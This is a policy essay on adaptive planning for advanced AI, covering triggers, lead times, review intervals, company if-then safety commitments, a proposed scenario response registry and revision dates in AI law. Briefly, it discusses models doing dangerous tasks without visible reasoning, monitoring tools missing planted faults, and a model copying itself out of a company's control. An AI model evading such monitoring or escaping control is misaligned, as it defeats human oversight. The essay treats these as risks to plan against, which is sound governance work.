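The Dutch Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and droughts, has a group of ten experts who watch for signs that its plan needs to change. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains how the programme chose its signposts, the things it monitors. Some are outside pressures, such as sea level, and others show how well the plan is performing, such as flood damage. Outside pressures usually give an earlier and clearer signal, but poor performance does more to convince people to act.

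The inspectorate has the same choice. It could count the dangerous faults its inspectors missed and others found later. That count would persuade any minister, but it would come after the harm. The share of problems that models solve without written reasoning gives earlier warning, though a minister may not see why it matters. It is sensible to watch both and use the early signpost as the cue to prepare.

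Haasnoot and colleagues ask whether each signpost is measurable, early enough and reliable, whether it will convince the people who have to act, and whether it fits how their institution makes decisions. Planners can easily neglect the last two. Some people involved in the Dutch programme doubted that it needed the new system, since it already used scenarios and revised its plans every six years. They were more willing to accept a signpost when they knew why the experts had chosen it.

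Several signposts give stronger evidence than one only if they are reasonably independent. Two benchmarks made of similar coding tasks give little more evidence than one.

### Mapping what can follow

Planners also need to know what they can switch to when an action stops being enough. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to map these options. Each action has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's "sell-by date", which varies between scenarios. A rough range is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

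For every scenario, planners estimate each action's sell-by date, which is when it stops being enough. They discard the actions that don't work and join the rest into routes, with each new action beginning when the previous one reaches its sell-by date. The result resembles a metro map, with stations where planners can switch to another action and terminals where an action is no longer enough.

In the paper's example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and the planner can switch to any of four actions. A and D then meet the targets for the rest of the century in every scenario. B lasts only about five years. C lasts the century in every scenario but one, when the planner has to switch again to A, B or D. This gives nine possible routes, and a scorecard compares their costs and side effects. A planner who compared only the first steps might choose B because it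 was cheap, then have to pay for another change about five years later.

A map for the inspectorate might look like this (again, the entries are illustrative):

| Way of checking models | When it stops being enough | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reasoning that models write out | Models do dangerous tasks without writing it out | Examine internal activity, or restrict use |
| Examine models' internal activity | The tools miss faults that inspectors have planted as a test | Restrict use |
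| Restrict models to approved uses | Anyone can download equally capable models | Nothing on this map, so the ministry has to write a new plan |

The map also shows what the ministry should do now to keep later options open. If the statute lets inspectors see only a model's output, they cannot examine its internal activity until parliament amends the law, which might take a year. Including that power from the start would take little extra effort. The plan can also set triggers for good news. For example, if Britain's allies agreed on a common safety test, the inspectorate could drop its own version and use the staff elsewhere.

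### How lead time sets the trigger

When the signpost is growing exponentially, planners can turn the last safe moment to start the next action into a level of the signpost:

trigger = level at which the action has to be working ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose an AI company needs a safeguard in place by the time AI can do tasks that take people 160 hours, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will double three times during the work, so the company has to start when AI can do tasks of 160 ÷ 2^3 = 20 hours. If it doubles every two months, it will double six times, and the company has to start at 160 ÷ 2^6 = 2.5 hours.

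| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 2 minutes |

The company should generally use the fastest growth it thinks plausible. Faisal reports METR's November 2026 figures as about 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would have passed 20 hours in early August and would reach 160 hours in late June 2027. A company that had assumed a doubling every four months and started in August would finish more than a month late, although its assumption was only slightly wrong.

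A company using the 2.5-hour trigger would have started work on the safeguard in late 2025. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes that August, and Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by December. The safeguard would be ready by the end of 2026, about six months early.

The lead time includes measurement and approval as well as building. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, publishes a reading only once the model is public, and doesn't measure every model. Managers then have to approve the project. If measurement takes a month and approval takes two, the lead time rises to 15 months and the four-month trigger falls from 20 hours to 12. The readings may also be wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found. Allowing for that lowers the trigger to about 5 hours.

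If AI has already passed the trigger, the company should start building the safeguard immediately and decide what to do until it is ready. For example, it might keep its most capable models away from the work that makes the safeguard necessary. The company could also try to shorten the lead time. In the two-month column, cutting it from 12 months to six raises the trigger from 2.5 hours to 20.

### False alarms and missed ones

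A very early trigger will often turn out to have been unnecessary. Whether it is still worth having depends on how the cost of a false alarm compares with the cost of a missed one. The company should act when

chance that waiting would be too late > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed alarm)

Suppose the length of task AI can complete has reached 2.5 hours, and the company sees a 10% chance that this length is doubling every two months. Starting too early would cost 1 and finishing too late would cost 20. (These figures are also illustrative.) Starting now has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the company should start. If finishing late cost only 4, waiting would have an expected cost of 0.4, and the company should wait. The more finishing late would cost, the smaller the chance of fast growth needed to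 justify starting now.

Kolt and colleagues argue that missed alarms can be especially harmful in connected systems, because the harm from delay can multiply as a failure spreads from one system to the next, while the harm from acting early tends to just add up. They propose that a regulator tighten a safety standard when interim tests show a dangerous capability, without waiting for a final estimate of the risk. This argument is strong for an AI system that runs a power grid, but much weaker for one that works in isolation.

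Planners can limit the harm from false alarms by acting in stages. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by their statistical strength. A weak signal justifies research or preparation, while a large investment such as a flood barrier normally needs a strong one. But if the barrier would take 20 or 30 years to build and the possible damage is great, planners may have to start building after only a weak signal.

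The company could do the same. Suppose six of its 12 months go on design, which is cheap, and six on construction. It can start the design when AI reaches 2.5-hour tasks and the construction when AI reaches 20-hour tasks. If task length doubles every two months, the design will be finished just as AI reaches 20 hours, and the safeguard will be ready when AI reaches 160. If growth is slower, the company can keep the finished design until AI reaches 20 hours, and it will have spent very little.

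Research is useful as a first stage only if its findings can move the plan to the next one. When the Dutch experts saw signs that the sea might rise faster than their scenarios assumed, the Delta Programme commissioned more research and left its schedule unchanged. That may well have been right, but an organisation can also commission research to avoid a decision. Planners can guard against this by agreeing beforehand which findings would move them to the next stage.

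### If-then commitments in AI companies' safety policies

Leading AI companies have built triggers, often called if-then commitments, into their safety policies. If tests show that a model has a specified capability, the company has to have a specified safeguard in place. According to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels, OpenAI classes risks as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches a higher level needs stronger safeguards, and the policies Mengesha examined committed the companies to stopping work or withholding the model if those safeguards were missing.

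The policies contain most of the parts a trigger needs. Early-warning tests serve as the signposts and provide some lead time. The policies also name the body that decides and the documents it has to see, such as a report on the model's capabilities.

Several companies applied these commitments in 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because the models might contain dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The companies could not prove that their models were dangerous, but could not rule it out either. Acting whenever a danger cannot be ruled out will cause more false alarms than waiting for proof, but it gives a company a clear course to follow when the evidence is mixed, which is likely to be most of the time.

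### A registry of response plans

Mengesha objects that these triggers are internal to each company and cover each kind of hazard separately. The policies have no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, which would leave everyone unsure how dangerous it was, or for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. They also leave out how cloud providers, governments and rival companies would respond, so these organisations might not discuss this until a crisis is under way.

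Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation. In these experiments, players could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough money together. When they didn't know how much would be enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Each player expected less from the others and so gave less. AI companies that don't know where the danger lies, or what their rivals would do about it, may behave the same way.

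His proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with changing membership would write a set of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do, and the money and staff they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, and regular exercises would test the plans. The scenarios could be shared widely, and the plans only with the participants and the authority.

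Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when one of their triggers was met.

Companies have reasons to resist publishing triggers. Doing so limits what managers can do later, and vagueness is useful in dealing with regulators and competitors. Everyone would benefit from better coordination, but the company that slows down would bear most of the burden. If triggers went off too often, people would stop trusting them and push to relax them. Keeping the indicators up to date also takes steady funding, and without it the system would be reduced to occasional check-ins.

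Mengesha also accepts that the registry could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or come under the influence of the companies or of officials who want more power. Companies might file impressive plans that they could not carry out, which might make everyone feel safer than they were. The bond would discourage empty promises, but it would also give a company a reason to set its triggers so high, or word them so loosely, that it would never lose the money. Someone would have to reject such filings and rule on whether a trigger had been met.

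A global registry is unrealistic while the leading countries distrust one another. Mengesha would start with a single country, a pair such as the United States and Britain, or a group of companies. He says a basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. The basic version seems worth trying even without bonds or rewards, because the exercises alone would reveal some conflicts between plans. For example, a company might rely on a cloud provider to shut down a runaway model while the provider waits for a government order.

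### How triggers fail

A trigger is useless if it lies beyond the range that the measure can cover. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. The warning about readings above 16 hours followed in May, and METR did not publish results from a set with much longer tasks until November.

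Planners would therefore have been unable to measure whether AI had crossed the 20-hour trigger in the example above for about six months, during which it probably did. Planners can choose a measure that extends well beyond the trigger and name a substitute in advance. They can also treat saturation as the trigger, since it is evidence of rapid progress when the best models have nearly exhausted a test. The new tasks also have a weakness, because most of their human completion times are estimates, according to Faisal.

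Ambiguous evidence is harder to plan for. Suppose a government had agreed to act once AI doubled the pace of research at a leading company. Officials could not have determined from METR's October assessment of Anthropic whether that had happened. The AI Futures Project derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from the assessment, which is too close to two to settle the question. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain, and the redactions would have kept officials from judging the evidence themselves.

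Different measures of the same thing can also disagree. AI has already passed 20 hours on METR's measure. But Faisal reports that Naam estimates only 16 minutes for real work inside OpenAI at 80% success. From that starting point, AI would need another two years of four-month doublings to reach 20 hours. A trigger therefore has to specify the test, the success rate and whose measurement counts. It should also include a rule for doubtful cases, such as acting unless the company can show that the model is below the threshold.

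A company may also redefine a threshold, or what follows from it, when keeping to it becomes burdensome. The nearest documented case from 2025 is a provision, written in advance, for doing this. Mengesha reports that Anthropic allows for lowering the required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. The argument is that one company's safeguards cannot prevent a danger that a rival without them has already created. But the clause lets the least careful developer set the standard for the others, and it removes protection as the danger becomes more widespread.

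Some changes to thresholds are justified, because people learn more about what a test measures. The company should make them before a model comes close to the threshold, and publish the result under both the old definition and the new one. If it changes the definition after seeing the result, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or is avoiding the consequences of crossing the threshold.

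Finally, a trigger achieves nothing if nobody has to respond to it. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that included binding AI reporting requirements. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Kolt and colleagues note, ending the duties under it while AI was still advancing quickly. A law or a contract is harder to cancel than an executive order or a company's own policy. Within an organisation, the plan can name a deputy in case the responsible person leaves, release the money automatically, and require anyone who decides not to act to explain why in writing by a fixed date.

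## Setting the date of the next review and carrying it out

A trigger catches only changes someone decided to watch for. The inspectorate's 60% hiring trigger would never go off if the share of posts filled on time slid from 90% to 65% over three years. No trigger would go off if another ministry gradually took over half the inspectorate's work. People find such changes by reviewing the whole plan on a fixed date. But if they rely on fixed dates alone, they can be slow to respond to sudden changes. If the ministry reviews its plan every June and a breakthrough comes in July, it could follow an outdated plan for eleven months.

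Most plans therefore need both triggers and fixed dates. Reviews take staff time away from the work itself, so the planner also has to decide how far apart the fixed dates should be.

### The best interval

Suppose each review costs c and the planner holds one every T months, so that reviews cost c/T a month. The loss from an outdated plan depends on how far the best plan has moved since the last review. Assume that the best plan drifts at random, and that the loss grows with the square of the error, so a plan that is twice as wrong loses four times as much. Under random drift, the expected square of the error grows in proportion to time. If a plan that is one month old loses a per month, a plan that is t months old loses a × t per month. The loss rises from zero just after a review to aT just before the next one, and averages aT/2:

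average monthly cost = c/T + aT/2

The slope of this cost, −c/T² + a/2, is zero at the best interval:

T = √(2c/a)

Suppose that a review takes the AI safety institute 18 staff-days and that a is 1 staff-day a month. The best interval is then √36, or 6 months.

| Months between reviews | Cost of reviews | Loss from an outdated plan | Total staff-days a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
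| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one takes only 25% more staff time, so a rough estimate of a is enough. If a rises fourfold, the best interval falls to 3 months. An institute that kept reviewing every six months would then use 15 staff-days a month, compared with 12 if it reviewed every three.

Parts of an organisation can need different review intervals. In IMD's *When AI evolves quarterly, but your organization plans annually* (2026), the strategy professor Michael Yaziji argues that each department should reorganise at the pace of its own field, perhaps monthly for marketing and yearly for facilities management. He describes a procurement team that spent three months getting central approval for an AI tool. By then, two newer versions had replaced it. His evidence is anecdotal, but the formula supports his argument, since *a* differs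 between departments. Departments that depend on each other still need to meet, and intervals of 3, 6 and 12 months would bring them all together once a year.

### How far one group's forecasts moved in 2026

Past revisions give some idea of how fast a plan goes out of date. The AI Futures Project has published several revisions of its forecasts for an "automated coder", its name for AI that could replace a company's software engineers.

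| Published | Occasion | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Quarterly update | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Quarterly update, published late | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave their reasons for the April change. They had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks, added three new models, and shortened their estimates of how long AI's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. Readers who trust METR's data but not Kokotajlo's impression of one model can therefore accept part of the revision and reject the rest.

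The August figures are not strictly comparable with April's. The AI Futures Project had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed the forecasts did not. In August it decided that all its forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible.

Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months and then by about 7, over a total of roughly seven and a half months. Treating this as random drift gives

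(18² + 7²) ÷ 7.5 ≈ 50

so the typical error after six months is √(50 × 6), or about 17 months. Two revisions are far too few for a reliable estimate, and both were in the same direction. The forecasts have moved the other way before, though. Between July and November 2025, Lifland's median for AI at least as good as top experts went from 2033 to 2035. If a planner could predict the direction of the next revision, the plan should already allow for it.

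In November, a single event, METR's assessment of Anthropic, led to a much more sudden change. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that the more advanced superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, after the assessment, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027. They published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the main conclusions. They listed possible reasons why their August model had been so wrong but couldn't settle on one. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times. A review called at short notice may have to change the odds before anyone understands what happened, so it should also set an early date for a second review.

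### Adding triggers to the schedule

The interval formula can include some sudden changes. Suppose that one happens every 24 months on average and costs the institute 72 staff-days a month until someone notices. (These figures are illustrative too.) If the institute notices only at scheduled reviews, the change costs it 72 staff-days a month for half an interval on average. This adds

(72 ÷ 24) × T/2 = 3T/2

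to the monthly cost, which is the same as raising a from 1 to 4. The table compares ways of dealing with this, assuming that triggers catch every sudden change at once and never go off by mistake.

| When the institute reviews its plan | Staff-days a month |
|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 15 |
| Every 3 months | 12 |
| Only when a trigger goes off | 25 |
| Every 6 months and when a trigger goes off | 7 |

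Relying on triggers alone is the worst choice because the plan drifts for two years on average between sudden changes, and sometimes for much longer. Combining triggers with scheduled reviews is best, before counting the staff time needed to watch the signposts. If that took more than about 5 staff-days a month, the institute would do better to drop the triggers and hold a review every three months. Triggers that miss half the sudden changes are still useful, but they raise a to 2.5 and shorten the best interval to a little under four months.

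The model doesn't work when a sudden change does all its damage at once. If an AI system causes a disaster in an afternoon, it makes no difference whether the next review is in one month or six. Planners have to address that danger beforehand through shaping and hedging actions.

If new decisions take 12 months to have any effect, the plan in operation always rests on information at least 12 months old. This lead time adds 12a staff-days to the monthly total, or 12 staff-days when a is 1, however often the institute reviews the plan. Shortening the lead time would then help far more than adding reviews. The formula also ignores deadlines. A ministry that has to decide on its inspectorate by January 2027 can use a review held in December 2026 but not one held in February.

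### Reviewing a plan without changing it

Firms that set prices face a similar problem. In *Inattentive Producers* (2006), Ricardo Reis assumed that gathering and digesting information costs a firm money. The firms in his model plan at intervals and ignore the news in between. They wait longer if planning is expensive and replan sooner if their markets are volatile, as the interval formula also implies.

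*Optimal Price Setting with Observation and Menu Costs* (2011), by Fernando Alvarez, Francesco Lippi and Luigi Paciello, adds a cost of changing the price. Firms in the model often review a price and leave it alone. They set the date of the next review based on what they found at the last one, choosing an earlier date if the price was nearly far enough off to be worth changing. Both papers calculate what a perfectly rational firm would do, so they support the reasoning behind the formula more than any particular number of months.

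The institute can set its review dates in the same way. It should switch from Build to Split when q, the chance of early arrival, passes 0.375. A random drift typically takes four times as long to cover twice the distance, so if the board can safely wait three months when q is 0.275, it can wait about a year when q is 0.175, which is twice as far from the threshold.

Changing the plan has a cost too. Suppose that moving staff between Build and Split costs the institute the equivalent of 0.5 in payoff, and that the payoffs are otherwise the same as before. Changing from Build to Split is then worthwhile only if

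7 − q − 0.5 > 10 − 9q

which means q has to be above about 0.44. To justify changing back, q has to fall below about 0.31. Between those values the institute should keep whichever plan it has, so it won't reorganise its staff every time q moves from 0.36 to 0.39 and back. The board should agree on the cost of changing when it adopts the plan. Otherwise, members who dislike the new evidence can exaggerate the cost to avoid acting on it.

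A rolling plan is another way to limit disruption. Planners fix the near term and redraw the rest at each review. The institute might commit staff and money for six months and sketch the following two and a half years. At each review, it would make commitments for the next six months and extend the sketch to keep the plan three years long. Staff would know what they were doing for the current half-year.

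Manufacturers have long known that constant replanning causes trouble. A factory that recalculates its production schedule every week may respond to a small change in forecast sales by moving orders for dozens of parts, some of which its suppliers have already started making. Operations researchers call this "nervousness", and the usual remedy is to freeze the first few weeks of the schedule. In simulations such as those in Zhao and Lee's *Freezing the Master Production Schedule for Material Requirements Planning Systems under Demand Uncertainty* (1993), freezing has generally made schedules steadier but left the factory slower to respond to demand. A research institute has less to reschedule than a factory, but people are harder to reschedule than parts. If a funder changed its priorities every quarter, good applicants would soon stop applying.

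### Carrying on after an assumption has failed

Planners can hold a review on time, with the right information, and still fail to change the plan. Rydmark's *Supporting the Assessment of Assumptions in Command and Control* describes a 2011 study by Brehmer and Thunholm in which military staffs did not replan in time, even though they had received information indicating that the assumptions behind their plans no longer held. Riese and colleagues found much the same in 2008.

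The staffs had the information, so better monitoring alone would not have helped them. Rydmark suggests that they may have missed its significance because they had no adequate technique for assessing assumptions. NATO's planning directive calls for a risk evaluation of every assumption but gives little guidance beyond a template. Brehmer and Thunholm's results suggest that staffs can replan in time if they identify beforehand the crucial assumptions and the early signs that those assumptions are failing, but Rydmark calls this evidence limited and uncertain. He wants a technique that staffs can use under time pressure, without outside experts or statistics on past cases. A review called after a sudden change in AI needs to work under the same conditions.

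People may also understand the bad news and refuse to act on it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive dividing up research money. Some chose which of two divisions to support, and others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. Staw then told them how the chosen division had done and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other groups, including those who had inherited someone else's bad choice, averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

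The students in the experiment risked only imaginary money, but banks have behaved similarly. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. The departures may not have caused the write-offs, since a bank in trouble might replace its managers and clean up its accounts for the same reason. Still, the study and the experiment together are a good reason to have someone other than the plan's author lead the review.

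In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw compared several remedies and found that people put less additional money into a failing product when they had set minimum targets in advance, or when they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Triggers agreed on beforehand serve as these targets, and a written record of the reasons for each decision lets a board judge how it was made.

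At a review, planners should count only costs and benefits that are still to come. Suppose a funder has spent 6 units of money on a training programme, needs another 3 to finish it, and now expects the finished programme to be worth 2. The funder should stop, because finishing would cost more than the programme would be worth, and the 6 is gone either way. That spending may still have bought something useful, such as teaching materials, that makes another project cheaper.

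### What to do at the review

The review should start by checking old forecasts, before anyone argues about new ones. The AI Futures Project writes a detailed scenario of what it expects, later checks whether events are roughly following it, and estimates how fast they are moving by comparison. It then speeds up or slows down its forecast. In August it estimated that progress was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also noted that the scenario had been wrong about China, which did not appear to have combined its AI projects by mid-2026.

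The result depends partly on how the planner averages the scores. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over individual predictions. They gave reasons for preferring the lower figures. The result also depends on the measure. By November, the group estimated that AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Planners should choose the measure and the method of averaging before they see the results.

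Planners can score some forecasts early. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, METR had measured a model at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative with ten months left in the year. METR's November figure of about 40 hours suggests that this revised judgment was right. A planner who waited until December to score the forecast would have used it for nine months too long.

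A surprise should reduce confidence in the model that failed to predict it, by an amount planners can calculate. Suppose a board is 90% confident in a model that gives some event a 4% chance, and puts the other 10% on a rival model that gives it 30%. (These figures are illustrative.) If the event happens, confidence in the favoured model should fall to

(0.9 × 0.04) ÷ (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 55%

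The board should now give the rival nearly as much weight.

Next, the planners go through the list of assumptions and record whether each one is holding, weakening or failing, along with the latest evidence and its date. They should not count old evidence again as new support. Someone who did not write the plan can argue that each important assumption has failed, which forces the others to connect the news with the plan, something the military staffs did not do. The planners should also ask what has changed that is not on the list.

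The planners then update their futures, dropping any whose starting point is now impossible, and revise the odds. Each planner should write down odds before the discussion, so that the most senior person's view doesn't become everyone's. They then use the new odds to compare the plans again and recalculate the switching values. If the choice of plan has become sensitive to an assumption that nobody is monitoring, that assumption needs a signpost.

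Then they decide whether to keep the plan, change it or stop. A decision to stop should specify what happens to the resources it frees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed, so the total hardly changed. The restriction made work on Astra safer, but a board that wanted to slow down research as a whole would have needed to restrict the computing power itself.

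Whatever the decision, the planners write down their reasons, the odds they used and the strongest objection. At the next review they can then check their reasoning instead of relying on memory, and readers can see when a document no longer reflects the planners' views. *AI 2027* would have benefited from such a note when it appeared. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. The scenario kept the earlier date because he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Many readers took 2027 as the group's firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that their medians had been somewhat later.

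Before the planners leave a review, they set the date of the next one and say who will run it. They can start from the interval formula, choose an earlier date if the plan is close to a switching value, and make sure the review comes before the next of the plan's last safe dates.

### OpenAI's dated goals for automated research

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set two public goals for automating its own work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to have an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, as The Decoder reported. The company acknowledged that it might fail completely. Publishing the dates gave outsiders two fixed times to check whether it had met its goals.

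On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, repeated the claim at a developer conference on 29 September.

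OpenAI published a lot of evidence with the announcement. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI's figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. OpenAI also had much more computing power than before, which could account for some of the extra experiments.

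The agents' measured achievements were more modest. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

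It is hard to tell whether OpenAI met its goal, because its definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. Given the same figures, someone who expects an intern to need frequent guidance could reasonably agree with the company, while someone who wanted tasks lasting several days done reliably could disagree. OpenAI had also said that the system would significantly accelerate research. In September it reported that many of its staff felt a meaningful acceleration, but warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

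OpenAI kept the March 2028 date for its second goal, an automated researcher, and said it was making strong progress. The wording of this goal also leaves room for dispute. The Decoder described a system able to run independent research projects, while OpenAI wrote in September of a researcher working under human supervision. An outside body that wants to judge the result in 2028 should ask the company now which tasks would count, what success rate they require, and how much supervision is allowed.

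The target date for a goal is also a time to ask whether the goal is still wise. On the day OpenAI announced its success, Pachocki wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had safety standards in common. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it would slow or stop development if the risk became unacceptable. A review of the 2028 goal would therefore have to cover both whether OpenAI is on schedule and what evidence of safety it needs before going further. Anyone outside the company whose plans depend on the outcome should hold their own review well before March 2028, given the AI Futures Project's November forecasts.

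## Revision dates in law and in AI companies' safety policies

Anyone who sets a public goal can change it before the date arrives. This lets them use what they have learned, but it also lets them weaken the goal when meeting it becomes expensive. The two kinds of revision are hard to tell apart because they tend to happen at the same time. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model it can't make safe. It will learn most about what the promise requires when it has such a model, which is also when it would lose the most money by keeping its word.

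### What happens if nobody acts

Lawmakers and companies have four main tools for scheduling revision. The main difference between them is what happens if the people responsible do nothing.

| Tool | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | An official has to assess the rule by a fixed date | The rule continues unchanged |
| Sunset clause | The rule has an expiry date, and lawmakers can renew it | The rule ends |
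| Staged duty | A stricter duty starts on a fixed date | The duty starts |
| Required update | An organisation has to re-examine its own policy at fixed intervals | The old policy continues, and the organisation has broken a law or a promise |

Lawmakers commonly fail to act by a revision date, often for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the rule. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection when they shared information about cyberattacks. It lapsed under its sunset clause on 30 September 2025, amid a dispute over government spending, and Congress revived it about six weeks later.

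A sunset clause favours whoever can block a vote to renew the law. That suits emergency powers, which are more dangerous if they last too long than if they end too soon. With a safety duty, ending too soon is usually the greater danger, so a review clause is safer, although it may leave an outdated rule in place for years. Duties that take effect in stages give companies time to prepare, but they also let opponents campaign against each duty before its start date.

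### Dates in current laws

The table lists the main revision dates in European and American AI law, along with the two staged duties that the EU has postponed.

| Law | Date | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Every year | European Commission | Assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| EU AI Act | 2 December 2027 | Providers and users of stand-alone high-risk AI, such as hiring software | Start meeting the high-risk duties |
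| EU AI Act | 2 August 2028 | Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI | Start meeting the high-risk duties |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2028, then every four years | European Commission | Report on whether to add areas of high-risk use or change the system of supervision |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2029, then every four years | European Commission | Evaluate the whole Act |
| California's SB 53 | At least once a year | Large AI developers | Review their safety frameworks |
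| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2027, then every year | California Department of Technology | Recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Every year, once the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large AI developers | Review their safety frameworks |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | 31 January 2027 | The Pentagon | Report to Congress on planning for advanced AI |

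The European reviews come from Article 112 of the Act as adopted in 2024. The Commission can change some parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses and the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. For most other changes, including new bans, the Commission has to propose a law, which both bodies must pass.

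The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI inside products. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The Commission sought the delay mainly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. It had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

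The EU had learned something about its own readiness, but nothing that made high-risk AI look less dangerous. The same amendment tightened the Act by banning AI apps that make fake nude images of people. But even a justified postponement may lead companies to take the next date less seriously. Suppose a company loses 2 units if it prepares and lawmakers then postpone the duty, and 5 units if it waits and they don't. Waiting loses less on average if the chance of postponement is above 5 ÷ (5 + 2), or 71%. One delay is unlikely to convince many companies that the chance is that high, but a second might.

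In California, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement is probably more useful than the yearly review, which a developer can complete without changing anything. The Department of Technology's recommendations have no effect until the legislature acts on them.

The American defence act required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee studies how AI might develop over several years, including towards artificial general intelligence, and what policies the military would need. The act requires only one report and ends the committee on 31 December 2027. Unless Congress acts, the Pentagon will then have no committee to revise its long-range plan for AI.

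### Review intervals at the companies

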